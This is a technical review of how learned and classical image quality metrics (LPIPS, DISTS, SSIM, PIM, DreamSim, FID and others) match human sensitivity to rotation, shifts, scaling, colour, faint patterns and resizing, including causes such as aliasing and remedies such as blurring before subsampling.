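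The borders could also have affected the results. To avoid gaps at the edges, the researchers surrounded each colour image with mirrored copies of itself before transforming and cropping it, so some mirrored content enters the frame. At a rotation of 0.1 or 0.2 degrees, however, even the corners of a TID2013 picture move by only about a pixel, which brings in very little mirrored content to affect a metric's score. At the human threshold of 3.6 degrees, the corners move by about 20 pixels. If the observers saw pictures with the same borders, a visible seam might have helped them detect the rotation, in which case their true threshold would be higher than 3.6 degrees.

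#### Scale and translation

The results for scale are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, all six metrics reached their thresholds at enlargements of 0.7% to 0.9%, against about 3% for people. On TID2013, the same metrics needed 4.0% to 6.2%, which makes them less sensitive than people. Both sets contain full-size pictures, so it isn't obvious why a metric's threshold is five to eight times higher on TID2013. The researchers used only scale factors that produced images with an even number of pixels, and the resulting uneven steps may have contributed. Without an explanation for the difference, the results don't show whether these metrics are too sensitive or too tolerant of enlargement.

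For translation on ImageNet, only DISTS and PIM have ranges that include the human threshold of 0.23 degrees. Both ranges are very wide, and the DISTS range extends below zero, which is impossible for a threshold. Wide ranges are more likely to include the human threshold, so a criterion based only on inclusion favours imprecise estimates. PIM has the highest central value on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, as expected from its training on video.

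Whether the other four metrics react too strongly to small translations depends on which human experiment one trusts. Their thresholds on ImageNet are between 0.033 and 0.05 degrees. If the human threshold is 0.23 degrees, theirs are about a fifth of it or less, and the metrics are far too sensitive. But their thresholds are all above the classical figure of 0.024 degrees. They also equal two or three pixels at the design viewing distance, which is more than Ghildyal and Liu's participants needed to notice a shift.

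#### Colour

To score the metrics on colour, the researchers removed most of the images' own colour, tinted them with lights of 20 hues at eight strengths, and drew the boundary where each metric reached D = 0.44. They measured how far each boundary lay from the human ellipse. On ImageNet, PIM had the smallest error, 0.005 in the units of the diagram. RMSE came next with 0.008, and SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS each had 0.02. The errors have wide uncertainties, so this ranking is tentative, but it gives no sign that training on human judgements brought LPIPS or DISTS closer to human colour tolerance than RMSE, which only measures pixel differences.

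PerceptNet had the largest error, 0.05, and its ellipse pointed in a quite different direction from the human ellipse. The researchers traced this to the network's first layers, which turned every image greenish whatever the colour of the light. DISTS did best on the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the best metric for colour also depends on the image set.

#### A cut-off in the metric's own units

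No metric matched people on all four changes. The study also gives a cut-off for each metric, below which people supposedly cannot tell two images apart. Converting D = 0.44 back into the metrics' units gives cut-offs of 0.017 for LPIPS and DISTS, 0.016 for SSIM, 0.008 for PerceptNet and 3.09 for PIM.

The results for rotation and scale are a reason not to use such a cut-off as the margin ε in an invariance test. By the study's conversion, LPIPS reaches its cut-off of 0.017 when an ImageNet photograph turns by 0.15 degrees, which people can't see. On TID2013, it doesn't reach 0.017 until a picture is 5.7% larger, nearly twice the enlargement people need to notice it. The cut-offs are probably most useful for the kinds of distortion in TID2013, on which the researchers fitted the conversion.

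### The order of sensitivities

Matching human thresholds to within their measurement error is hard, so Alabau-Bosque and colleagues added an easier test. A metric passes if it is most sensitive to the changes that people are most sensitive to, even if its thresholds are wrong.

Rotation is measured in degrees and enlargement in percent, so to compare them the researchers expressed every change as the RMSE between the original and the altered image. Human sensitivity to a change is one divided by its RMSE at the detection threshold, so it is high when people notice a change that barely alters the pixels. A metric's sensitivity is how steeply D rises as the RMSE grows.

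On the ImageNet and TID2013 images, humans were most sensitive to scale, followed by translation, rotation, red–green light and yellow–blue light. On the two sets of small images, rotation ranked above translation. The order differed even though the human thresholds were the same for all four sets, because a given rotation alters more pixels in some images than in others.

Ranking the transformations by each metric's sensitivity, for five metrics on four image sets, gave 20 orders, and none matched the human order. (RMSE was excluded because it was the unit of measurement.) On ImageNet, for example, LPIPS was most sensitive to yellow–blue light, where people are least sensitive, and least sensitive to scale, where people are most sensitive. PerceptNet came closest, with an order on MNIST that differed from the human one only in swapping rotation and translation.

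That swap shouldn't be given much weight, because the human thresholds for rotation and translation are uncertain by around 40%, and the human order also changes between image sets. The division between geometry and colour is more informative. Relative to how much the pixels change, people are more sensitive to all three geometric changes than to either change of light, on every image set. The metrics reproduced this division in only four of the 20 cases, three of them PerceptNet's. They put red–green ahead of yellow–blue, as people do, in 11 of the 20, about what chance would give.

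### Changes that people can easily see

The detection threshold for rotation is the angle at which people begin to notice it. Metrics also have to get larger differences right, such as how much worse a rotation of 15 degrees looks than one of 5, which the threshold doesn't measure. *RAID-Database* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2024) measured these larger differences for 24 photographs altered by rotation, translation, scaling or noise, at nine levels each. Rotation went up to 18 degrees, translation to 0.63 degrees of visual angle and scaling to 9%.

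They used a method called maximum likelihood difference scaling. An observer sees two pairs of images, all made from the same photograph with the same kind of change, and picks the pair whose members look more different. The analysis assumes that each level i of the change has a perceived strength ψ_i and that judgements contain random noise with standard deviation σ. If one pair has levels 1 and 2 and the other has levels 3 and 4, the probability of choosing the second pair is

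Φ((|ψ₄ − ψ₃| − |ψ₂ − ψ₁|)/σ),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. The analysis then finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Dividing them by σ puts the strengths for different photographs and changes into a common unit, the noise in people's own judgements.

For one photograph in the dataset, the strengths are 0.55 at 2 degrees of rotation, 1.04 at 4 degrees, 1.42 at 6 degrees and 3.23 at 12 degrees. The original and the 4-degree copy therefore differ by 1.04, and the 6-degree and 12-degree copies differ by 1.81. People should choose the second pair about 78% of the time, according to the formula.

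The same strengths provide a check on the five-observer thresholds. If a change becomes detectable when its strength equals one unit of noise, the threshold for this photograph is about 3.8 degrees, close to the 3.6 that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found. The researchers also used a stricter presentation. They cropped each picture to a circle with soft edges so that observers couldn't use objects appearing or disappearing at the border, and placed the pictures out of line with each other to hide cues to sideways movement.

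The original data came from 105 observers who made 192 choices each, or 20,160 in all. That is one answer for each of the 210 comparisons behind each of the 96 curves. A curve therefore combines answers from different people, and its noise includes disagreement between them. A later release, *RAID-Dataset* (2025), doubles the data to 210 observers and over 40,000 comparisons.

#### The metrics on the same scale

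In *Response to Affine Transforms of Image Distance Metrics and Humans* (2025), Daudén-Oliver, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues applied difference scaling to the same six metrics on five of the photographs. They first ranked the photographs by how strongly people perceived the largest change in each, and compared that ranking with each metric's. For noise, the rank correlations ran from 0.60 to 0.80. For rotation, all six were negative, and those for RMSE, LPIPS and PIM were −0.90. These three metrics tended to give larger distances to the photographs in which people saw less rotation.

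None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with only five photographs a correlation has to be exactly 1 or −1 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The results therefore can't show that the metrics are unrelated to human judgement, and the negative values for rotation could change with another five photographs. The six metrics were also tested on the same photographs, so their agreement doesn't count as six independent results. A second comparison, across the four kinds of change within each photograph, gave average correlations between 0.08 and 0.32, each with a standard deviation above 0.4.

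The third comparison was between the shapes of the curves. Human responses to rotation, translation and scaling rise almost in a straight line, whereas the response to noise rises quickly and then levels off. After the researchers stretched every curve to the same height, all six metrics differed from the human curves by only 0.03 to 0.08 for the geometric changes, and even RMSE did as well as the learned metrics. This test is easy because stretching the curves removes differences in overall sensitivity and leaves two nearly straight lines to compare. The metrics differed more from one another on noise, where PIM differed from people by 0.06 on average, the other learned metrics by 0.14 to 0.18, and RMSE and SSIM by 0.39.

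#### How much the photograph matters

*On the RAID dataset of perceptual responses* (Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the RAID data, expressed each human threshold as the mean squared error between the original and the altered photograph. Thresholds were lowest for noise. People tolerated significantly more pixel error from rotation, translation or scaling, which suggests why a metric that adds up local differences would penalise geometric changes too heavily. Thresholds also differ widely between pictures, which an average hides.

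The rotation thresholds had a standard deviation of 62% of their mean across the 24 photographs. Part of that spread comes from measuring rotation in degrees, because turning a finely textured picture by one degree alters more pixels than turning a smooth one. People also use different cues in different pictures. A horizon or a wall makes a tilt easy to see, and thresholds were lower where horizontal and vertical structure made up more of the image (correlation −0.64). Two photographs without a dominant orientation had unusually high thresholds.

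This may also explain the negative correlations for rotation in the comparison with metrics. When a seascape with a sharp horizon and a smooth sky is tilted, few pixels change, but the tilt is obvious to a viewer. When a picture of dense foliage is tilted, many pixels change, but the tilt is hard to see.

Content affects the noise threshold in another way. The threshold was higher in photographs with more fine detail (correlation 0.71), because the detail hides the noise. The unit can't explain this, since noise of a given strength adds about the same squared error to any picture. A metric could therefore have an average rotation threshold of 3.6 degrees and still be too strict on foliage and too lenient on horizons. Testing for that requires comparing human and metric thresholds on each photograph.

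## Why a one-pixel shift changes a learned image metric

A one-pixel shift changes an LPIPS score for two reasons. LPIPS compares two images position by position, so it counts anything that has moved as a difference. Its neural network also shrinks its input by discarding values at regular intervals, and a shift changes which values it keeps.

### From two images to one distance

LPIPS usually uses AlexNet or VGG, which are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. Each filter responds to one pattern, such as a vertical edge, and its responses form a grid called a feature map. Later layers apply more filters to the maps from earlier ones, and LPIPS uses the maps from five layers.

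At each location in a layer, the responses of all the filters form a list of numbers. LPIPS scales every list to length one and subtracts the list for one image from the list at the same location in the other. It multiplies each difference by a weight for that filter, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over locations and sums over layers:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / H_l W_l) Σ_{h,w} ‖w_l ⊙ (y_{l,h,w} − y⁰_{l,h,w})‖²

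Layer l has H_l × W_l locations, y and y⁰ are the scaled lists for the two images, w_l holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item.

Zhang and colleagues fitted 1,472 of these weights for VGG. Their training images included shifted patches, so training might have made LPIPS somewhat more tolerant of shifts by lowering the weights of the filters that react most to them. But each filter has a single weight for the whole image, so training can't make LPIPS match an edge with the same edge one position to the left.

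When an image shifts by one pixel, a convolution on its own shifts the feature map by one location. Suppose a filter's responses along a row are 0,0,1,0,0 before the shift and 0,0,0,1,0 after it. The squared differences between the two rows add up to 2, the same total as if one edge had disappeared and an unrelated edge had appeared beside it.

### Subsampling without smoothing

Shrinking the feature maps often doesn't make a metric less sensitive to a one-pixel shift, even though the shift is only an eighth of a step in a deep layer whose neighbouring locations are eight pixels apart. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed why using max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map by keeping only the largest value in each group.

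Max-pooling the row 0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1 in pairs gives 0,1,0,1. Shifted by one place, the row becomes 0,1,1,0,0,1,1,0. Every pair now contains a 1, so max-pooling gives 1,1,1,1 and the pattern is lost.

Max-pooling in pairs combines two operations. The first takes the larger value of every two neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1. The second keeps every second value. Taking the maximum is harmless because its output shifts with the input. The subsampling causes the problem, because it returns 0,1,0,1 if it starts at the first value and 1,1,1,1 if it starts at the second. Engineers call this aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to spin backwards when the camera takes too few frames per second to follow the spokes.

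The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling. Replacing each value with a weighted average, half from the value itself and a quarter from each neighbour, changes the row to 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, depending on the starting point. Zhang combined the blur and the subsampling into one operation called BlurPool.

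In this example, the blur reduces the squared differences between the two outputs from 2 to 0.25. Part of that drop is lost contrast, because the blur halves the range of the output. This would also shrink the differences that a metric is supposed to detect. A smaller distance after a shift is therefore not enough to show that blurring improves a metric, and the metric's rankings need to be tested too.

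Repeated subsampling makes the problem worse. After one halving of resolution, the feature map is guaranteed to shift with the image only when the image moves by a multiple of 2 pixels. Each further halving doubles that figure, so in VGG's last block of filters, which comes after four halvings, the shift must be a multiple of 16. AlexNet subsamples from its first layer, which applies its filters only at every fourth pixel.

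Zhang found that blurring made image classifiers more consistent under shifts and slightly more accurate. In a revised version of *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss found that networks with blurring were stable on images similar to their training photographs, but on atypical images a one-pixel shift still had up to a 20% chance of changing the top answer. This is a concern for quality metrics because the noisy, smeared and compressed images they grade are often unlike the networks' training photographs.

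### How often a shift reverses a ranking

Ghildyal and Liu measured how a one-pixel shift affects both metrics and people. In the detection experiment described earlier, people called the two images the same 93% of the time when neither was shifted and 81% of the time when one was shifted by a pixel. That gap is more than three standard errors if the answers are independent, so a one-pixel shift is hard to see but not completely invisible.

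To test the metrics, they shifted both distorted copies in each of 36,344 image sets from the collection behind LPIPS and counted how often each metric's ranking of the copies flipped. The table also shows how well each metric agrees with human choices on unshifted images. If four of five raters picked one copy, a metric that also picks it scores 80% for that set. People score 73.9% on average because they often disagree with each other.

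| Metric | Agreement with people, 256-pixel images | Flips after 1 pixel, 64-pixel images | Flips after 1 pixel, 256-pixel images | Flips after 3 pixels, 256-pixel images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 61.4% | 13.08% | 3.16% | 13.73% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet), as published | 68.6% | 6.79% | 2.81% | 3.84% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet), retrained | 70.7% | 9.25% | 2.87% | 3.74% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet), redesigned | 70.5% | 3.48% | 0.57% | 1.50% |
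| DISTS | 68.8% | 5.57% | 2.85% | 4.03% |
| PIM-1 | 67.5% | 1.63% | 0.79% | 2.52% |
| E-LPIPS | 68.2% | 8.72% | 5.84% | 5.77% |

The fairest comparison is between the redesigned LPIPS and the retrained one, because they had the same training data. On 256-pixel images, a one-pixel shift caused a fifth as many flips in the redesigned version, but its agreement with people was about 0.2 points lower. A second version of the redesign, trained with the original LPIPS settings, had a flip rate of 0.66%.

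On these larger images, the published LPIPS is barely steadier than SSIM after a one-pixel shift. Its advantage appears at three pixels, where SSIM's flip rate has more than quadrupled and LPIPS's has risen by only about a third. Aliasing would produce roughly this result, because a one-pixel shift is enough to change which values the subsampling keeps. The results for PieAPP, another learned metric, point to aliasing more clearly. One version flipped 3.0% of rankings after a one-pixel shift, 1.4% after two pixels and 3.3% after three, as if it were steadier when the shift matched its sampling interval.

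E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over randomly transformed copies of the images. On 256-pixel images, it flipped about 5.8% of rankings regardless of the size of the shift. Because the rate didn't grow with the shift, the flips probably come mostly from the random transformations. Running the metric twice on unshifted images would show whether they do.

The figures for 64-pixel images are weaker evidence about invisible shifts. Those images are shrunken versions of the larger ones, so a one-pixel shift moves the content as far as a four-pixel shift would at full size. In the detection experiment, which used 256-pixel patches, participants said the original and shifted patches were the same for only 35% of four-pixel shifts.

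### Which design changes helped

Ghildyal and Liu tested the parts of their redesign mostly on AlexNet with 256-pixel images, where a one-pixel shift initially gave a flip rate of 2.87%. Most of the improvement came from blurring and from reducing the stride, the spacing at which the first layer applies its filters. BlurPool with a stride of two instead of four lowered the flip rate to 1.46%, and a stride of one lowered it to 0.66%. Agreement with people stayed between 70.4% and 70.7% throughout.

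The smaller stride takes more computing time because the first layer applies its filters at 16 times as many positions. For this reason, Zhang had reduced the stride in AlexNet's first layer only to two.

The position of the blur also affects the flip rate. A network normally sets negative responses to zero after each convolution, and Zhang placed the blur after that step. Moving it before the step lowered the flip rate from 0.66% to 0.57% at a stride of one, but raised it from 1.46% to 2.06% at a stride of two. Ghildyal and Liu think that blurring afterwards removes more fine detail, which is worthwhile only when a wide stride makes aliasing severe. A blur filter that adapts to the image content gave higher flip rates, between 2.6% and 3.0%.

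Padding is the border of extra pixels that lets filters work at the edge of an image. It can make features depend on their distance from the edge, which is another reason a shift can change them. A wider, mirrored border made AlexNet more tolerant of shifts, but not VGG or ResNet-18. A different padding scheme, which applies every element of a filter to every pixel, didn't help.

With blurring added, max-pooling gave better shift tolerance than average pooling but lower agreement with people. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to a later layer, raised agreement with people and had little effect on shift tolerance, as long as they were blurred too.

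Blurring also helps networks other than AlexNet. Adding BlurPool cut one-pixel flips from 3.01% to 0.66% in VGG and from 2.67% to 0.82% in ResNet-18, with no loss of agreement. In the much smaller SqueezeNet, flips fell from 7.41% to 2.03%, but agreement also fell by 0.4 points. On a separate set of compressed images, a one-pixel shift flipped 17 rankings with the redesigned LPIPS, compared with 59 for the retrained version and 90 for the published one.

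A metric could achieve all this by ignoring shifts of any size, so Ghildyal and Liu also checked whether the metrics gave larger distances to shifts that people noticed. The redesigned AlexNet version scored 0.771 and the retrained one 0.740, where 1 is perfect. The test had only 301 image pairs, so the improvement is tentative, but there is no sign that the new design ignores visible shifts.

### Learning from neighbouring video frames

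PIM achieves a similar tolerance in a different way. In *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric*, Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues (2020) trained it on pairs of frames a thirtieth of a second apart from 40,000 YouTube videos, without human ratings or object labels. Between the two frames, objects move slightly and the camera's noise changes, but the scene stays the same. The researchers hypothesized that people mostly ignore whatever doesn't last from one frame to the next.

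If X and Y are the two frames and Z is the network's description of them, training maximises a lower bound on

I(Z; X,Y) − I(X; Z | Y) − I(Y; Z | X),

where I measures shared information. The first term rewards a description that carries information about the pair. The other two penalise anything in it that comes from one frame and doesn't help to predict the other. The exact position of a moving edge is an example of information that the penalty discourages.

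PIM represents each image as a set of probability distributions, one for every location and scale, and compares two images by measuring how far apart their distributions are. In PIM-1, a simpler version, this measure reduces to a squared distance. PIM compares the distributions at matching locations, so its tolerance to small shifts has to come from the distributions themselves.

Bhardwaj and colleagues shifted the reference images in 64-pixel patches by up to five pixels. A two-pixel shift lowered MS-SSIM's agreement with human choices by more than seven points but hardly changed that of LPIPS or PIM. Ghildyal and Liu found that a two-pixel shift flipped 8.9% of LPIPS's rankings at the same image size. The two LPIPS results are compatible if the flips mostly cancel out or fall on pairs that divided the raters. If three of five raters prefer one copy, a metric that switches to the other drops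 only from 60% to 40% on that pair, and an opposite switch on another pair can offset the loss. Small shifts therefore seem to affect individual comparisons more than a metric's average agreement with raters.

PIM did better than LPIPS on a second task, which scores how well a metric orders image pairs by how easily people confuse them. After a two-pixel shift, PIM lost less than one point, two versions of LPIPS lost about three and seven, and MS-SSIM lost about 18. But Bhardwaj and colleagues assumed that the shift would not change people's answers and did not collect new ones. That assumption is reasonable when people judge which copy is closer, but much less so when they judge whether two images are identical. Ghildyal and Liu's participants called 44% of two-pixel shifts different even on larger patches, so some of the change in the metrics' scores may have been justified.

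It is also unclear how much of PIM's tolerance comes from training on video. Ghildyal and Liu suggest that neighbouring frames work like training examples with small shifts added. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that PIM agreed less with people when they replaced its video objective with a single-image one, but they measured this on unshifted images.

### Averaging over the whole picture

The texture part of DISTS gives up the place-by-place comparison and uses only each feature map's average response over the whole image. The structure part uses the correlation between the two images' maps. If μ is a map's mean, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two maps, the two similarities are, leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero,

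texture = 2μ_x μ_y / (μ_x² + μ_y²) and structure = 2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y²).

Suppose one feature map is 0,1,0,1 and the other is 1,0,1,0. Both means are 0.5, so the texture similarity is 1, the maximum, but the structure similarity is −1, the minimum. How much a shift changes the DISTS score therefore depends on the weights of these two terms. Ding and colleagues note that texture needs the larger total weight for DISTS to rate rearranged textures as similar.

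Taking averages isn't enough to remove the effect of aliasing. In Zhang's example, the outputs 0,1,0,1 and 1,1,1,1 have different means, and their texture similarity is 0.8. With the blur, both means are 0.75 and the similarity is 1. In place of max-pooling, DISTS squares the responses, applies a blur of this kind, subsamples and takes the square root.

Ding and colleagues tested SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS on 779 distorted photographs with human ratings, after moving the reference images sideways by 5%. The rank correlation with the ratings fell from 0.95 to 0.17 for SSIM, from 0.93 to 0.81 for LPIPS, and only from 0.954 to 0.948 for DISTS. They also converted LPIPS into DISTS one step at a time and tested each version on a mixture of shifts, rotations and enlargements. Changing the pooling raised the correlation only from 0.79 to 0.80. Replacing the place-by-place distance with whole-image statistics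 then raised it to 0.88, and training on pairs of patches from the same texture raised it to 0.93.

The small contribution of the pooling is compatible with Ghildyal and Liu getting most of their improvement from blurring, because Ding and colleagues used larger shifts. A 5% shift is at least 13 pixels at their image size. Blurring helps when content moves by a fraction of the distance between two locations in a feature map. When content moves by several locations, a metric has to compare features without requiring them to be in the same place. Participants in the detection experiment called 90% of nine-pixel shifts different, so a 13-pixel shift is also easy to see. Ding and colleagues assumed that it would leave quality ratings unchanged, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. After a one-pixel shift, DISTS flipped about as many rankings as LPIPS on 256-pixel images.

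### Transformers and newer metrics

Many recent vision systems use transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into non-overlapping square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) identifies this grid as a separate source of aliasing. With patches 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift moves one column of pixels out of every patch and another in, and the original patches reappear intact only after a shift of 16 pixels.

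The paper's remedy is to run an unchanged model several times with the grid in different positions, realign the outputs and average them, which multiplies the computation by the number of runs. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) instead redesigns the transformer, which also adds computation. Its classifications stayed the same about 99% of the time under shifts that included fractions of a pixel. In that test, pixels that left one side of the image re-entered on the other, which doesn't happen when a camera moves, but the model was also steadier than similar models under more realistic shifts. Neither remedy was designed for quality scores, and a more consistent classifier doesn't guarantee a more consistent metric.

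A metric that uses a different network may still compare images position by position. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026), which evaluates methods for matching points between images, compares features from the transformer DINOv3 patch by patch. It also reports LPIPS with AlexNet, so the older metric's weaknesses still matter.

DreamSim avoids the comparison by reducing each image to a single list of numbers. Its developers combined several pretrained transformers and fine-tuned them on human judgements. Most of the recent shift tests come from view synthesis, where a program renders a scene from a new camera position and small errors in that position are hard to avoid. In *MS-GS* (2025), DreamSim's score stayed almost flat when the picture moved by a few pixels, while SSIM fell steeply. DreamSim did respond to added patches of blur, so it wasn't insensitive to every change. *Benchmarking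 Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) likewise found that trimming a few pixels from the edges affected DreamSim least. It also found DreamSim less sensitive to damage in the background than in the foreground. The paper describes this as human-like, but it would be a drawback for anyone who wants to catch background flaws.

Recent results conflict on whether LPIPS and DISTS tolerate small image changes. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025) adopted both metrics after shifting images by 1%. SSIM fell to 0.375, barely above its score of 0.351 for a mean image, whereas the DISTS distance was 0.079 for the shifted image and 0.859 for the mean image. *HAPS* (2026), which tests metrics on computer-generated tissue stains, found that LPIPS and DISTS rose sharply at the smallest distortions. The two papers used very different images and standards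 of comparison. Almost any shifted photograph is better than a mean image, and a distance of 0.079 could still be larger than the difference between two good rendering methods. To show that the shift is harmless in practice, a test would have to check whether it changes the ranking of methods that are close in quality.

General-purpose language models that accept images now match human choices better than these specialised metrics. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026), GPT-5.4 agreed with people on 77.9% of comparisons between the outputs of image-generation and editing methods, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 76.1%, against 72.9% for DreamSim and 69.5% for LPIPS. Those figures don't measure how often the models would change their choice after a one-pixel shift. High agreement is a poor guide to stability, since LPIPS agreed with people seven points more often than SSIM but changed its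 choice after a shift almost as often.

Another option is to align the images first and leave the metric unchanged. *Aligning Misaligned Benchmarks for Single-View Novel View Synthesis* (2026) matches points between a rendered view and the real photograph, estimates the camera position that best fits those matches, and computes the metrics only on the parts of the scene visible in both. Ding and colleagues had warned that alignment takes substantial computation and works poorly on badly distorted images. Alignment also removes every offset, including those caused by real errors in the scene's geometry, so it is better suited to comparing how pictures look than to testing whether objects are in the right place.

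## Faint patterns, compression and resizing

Compression and resizing preserve a picture's content but change its pixels slightly almost everywhere. Whether people notice the changes depends on how strong they are, how fine they are and what part of the picture they fall on. Vision scientists have long studied these effects with striped patterns, and their results indicate which errors a metric should give less weight.

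### What people overlook

The contrast of a striped pattern is how far its light and dark bars depart from the average brightness. Researchers measure its fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light–dark pairs that fit into one degree of visual angle. People are most sensitive to patterns of about 2 to 4 cycles per degree. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, each light–dark pair in these patterns is 15 to 30 pixels wide. Faint stripes with pairs of that width can be visible when equally faint stripes two pixels wide are not. A metric should therefore discount faint errors that are very fine or very gradual, such as a slight darkening across the whole picture in the gradual case.

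How much a metric should discount a pattern depends on viewing distance, because stepping back raises the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree. According to a test report from the University of Cambridge, only metrics that account for the display's physical size can predict that JPEG artifacts are less visible from further away. SSIM and LPIPS receive only pixels, so they give the same score at any distance.

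Busy texture hides noise, an effect called masking. Grain that is obvious in a clear sky can disappear in foliage, which is why the RAID photographs with more fine detail had higher noise thresholds. A metric should give the same noise less weight in busy areas.

In 1975, Georgeson and Sullivan had people adjust the contrast of stripes of many widths until they looked as strong as a reference pattern. When the reference was faint, very fine and very coarse stripes needed extra contrast to match it, but when it was strong, people chose nearly the same contrast for every width. This effect, called contrast constancy, means that a metric should discount fine stripes only when they are faint.

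### Testing 34 metrics with stripes

In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran 34 full-reference metrics through versions of these experiments. To test contrast sensitivity, they gave each metric a plain grey image and one with a patch of faint stripes. To test masking, they put a background of stripes or noise in both images and added the patch to only one.

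They scored both tests by correlating the metric's outputs with the contrast of the patches, set at several multiples of the human detection threshold. A metric that matches human perception gives about the same output for every patch at twice the threshold, whatever the patch's width or background, and a lower output for every patch at the threshold. For constancy, they found the contrast at which the metric gave the same difference from plain grey for the test stripes as for the reference stripes, then measured the error against Georgeson and Sullivan's data.

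The table shows selected results. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale. HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP are explicit models of early human vision.

| Metric | Contrast sensitivity (higher is better) | Masking by stripes (higher is better) | Masking by noise (higher is better) | Contrast-matching error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
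| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

SSIM responds most to the finest patterns, so it gives too much weight to fine errors and too little to the medium-width ones that people see best. MS-SSIM mostly corrects this by comparing the images at several scales. ColorVideoVDP scores best on contrast sensitivity, but it is based on the same model of human thresholds that the test uses as its standard.

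LPIPS predicts masking well, although it wasn't trained on masking data. Hammou and colleagues also credit MS-SSIM with predicting masking, because a plot of its responses has roughly the right shape, but its scores are much less impressive. They are only about 0.1 higher than PSNR's scores of 0.45 and 0.47, and the shared background has almost no effect on PSNR, which depends only on the difference between the two images. SSIM does slightly better than MS-SSIM when the background is noise.

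Ghildyal and Liu's shift-tolerant redesign of LPIPS does no better on masking than PSNR. The cause isn't clear, because it may differ from the original in training as well as design. But the result is a reason to retest a metric's other invariances after repairing one.

None of the metrics predicted constancy. Those that give less weight to fine or coarse patterns do so by about the same amount at every contrast, so they still underrate these patterns when they are plainly visible. PSNR treats all stripe widths alike, which is right for strong stripes but wrong for faint ones. MS-SSIM has the lowest error of all the metrics tested, yet its behaviour doesn't change between faint and strong patterns as it should, so a low error here isn't evidence that a metric predicts constancy.

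#### Common images and cluttered ones

Striped patches are a long way from photographs. Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues (2023), in *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics*, looked for a similar regularity in ordinary pictures. They were testing an old hypothesis that vision is adapted to the statistics of natural scenes. They defined a metric's sensitivity as the distance it reports per unit of pixel error,

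S = D(x, x̃) / ‖x − x̃‖,

where x is the original and x̃ the distorted copy. They then added weak noise to about 48,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a generative model to estimate how probable each image was.

The model gave smooth images higher probabilities than cluttered ones, and the five metrics tested, including MS-SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, were generally more sensitive to noise in the more probable images. A formula with two probability-related factors predicted their sensitivity with a correlation of 0.77. This pattern fits with masking, since clutter hides noise, but it doesn't establish that probability is the cause. Sensitivity also fell as image contrast rose, which could explain part of the pattern. Hepburn and colleagues used noise that people could barely see, because they didn't trust the metrics on invisible changes, so the formula may not hold below the detection threshold.

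### Resizing and JPEG in the Fréchet Inception Distance

Developers of image generators usually have no original for each generated picture, so they compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The most common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, for which lower is better. Software resizes every image to 299 × 299 pixels and passes it through Inception, a network trained to recognise objects, which turns it into 2,048 numbers. For each set, the software computes the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which records how they vary together. The distance is

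FID = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½),

where the hats mark the generated set and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With one feature instead of 2,048, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Means of 2 and 2.5 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 would give 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29.

Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that the score depends heavily on how the software resizes and saves the images. Shrinking a 1024-pixel photograph to 299 pixels leaves one pixel for about every 12 in the original. The image library PIL widens its filter to average over all of them. The resizing functions in two common FID programs, based on PyTorch and TensorFlow, always blended only the four nearest pixels, ignoring about two thirds of the photograph. This aliasing makes hair and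 the rims of glasses look jagged.

Parmar and colleagues shrank one set of real face photographs in several ways and computed the FID between the results, which should have been close to zero. The FID was 0.64 between the versions made with PIL's bilinear and bicubic filters, but 4.36 between the PyTorch version and PIL's bicubic version. StyleGAN2, a leading face generator at the time, scored 2.98 against the real photographs. Switching from PIL's bicubic filter to PyTorch therefore produced a larger FID than replacing the real faces with generated ones.

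Resizing both sets with the same function removes most, but not all, of the discrepancy. StyleGAN2's score was then 2.98 with PIL's bicubic filter and 2.75 with the PyTorch function. The PyTorch function resizes less accurately but gives the lower, better score, probably because aliasing destroys detail that would have helped to tell the two sets apart.

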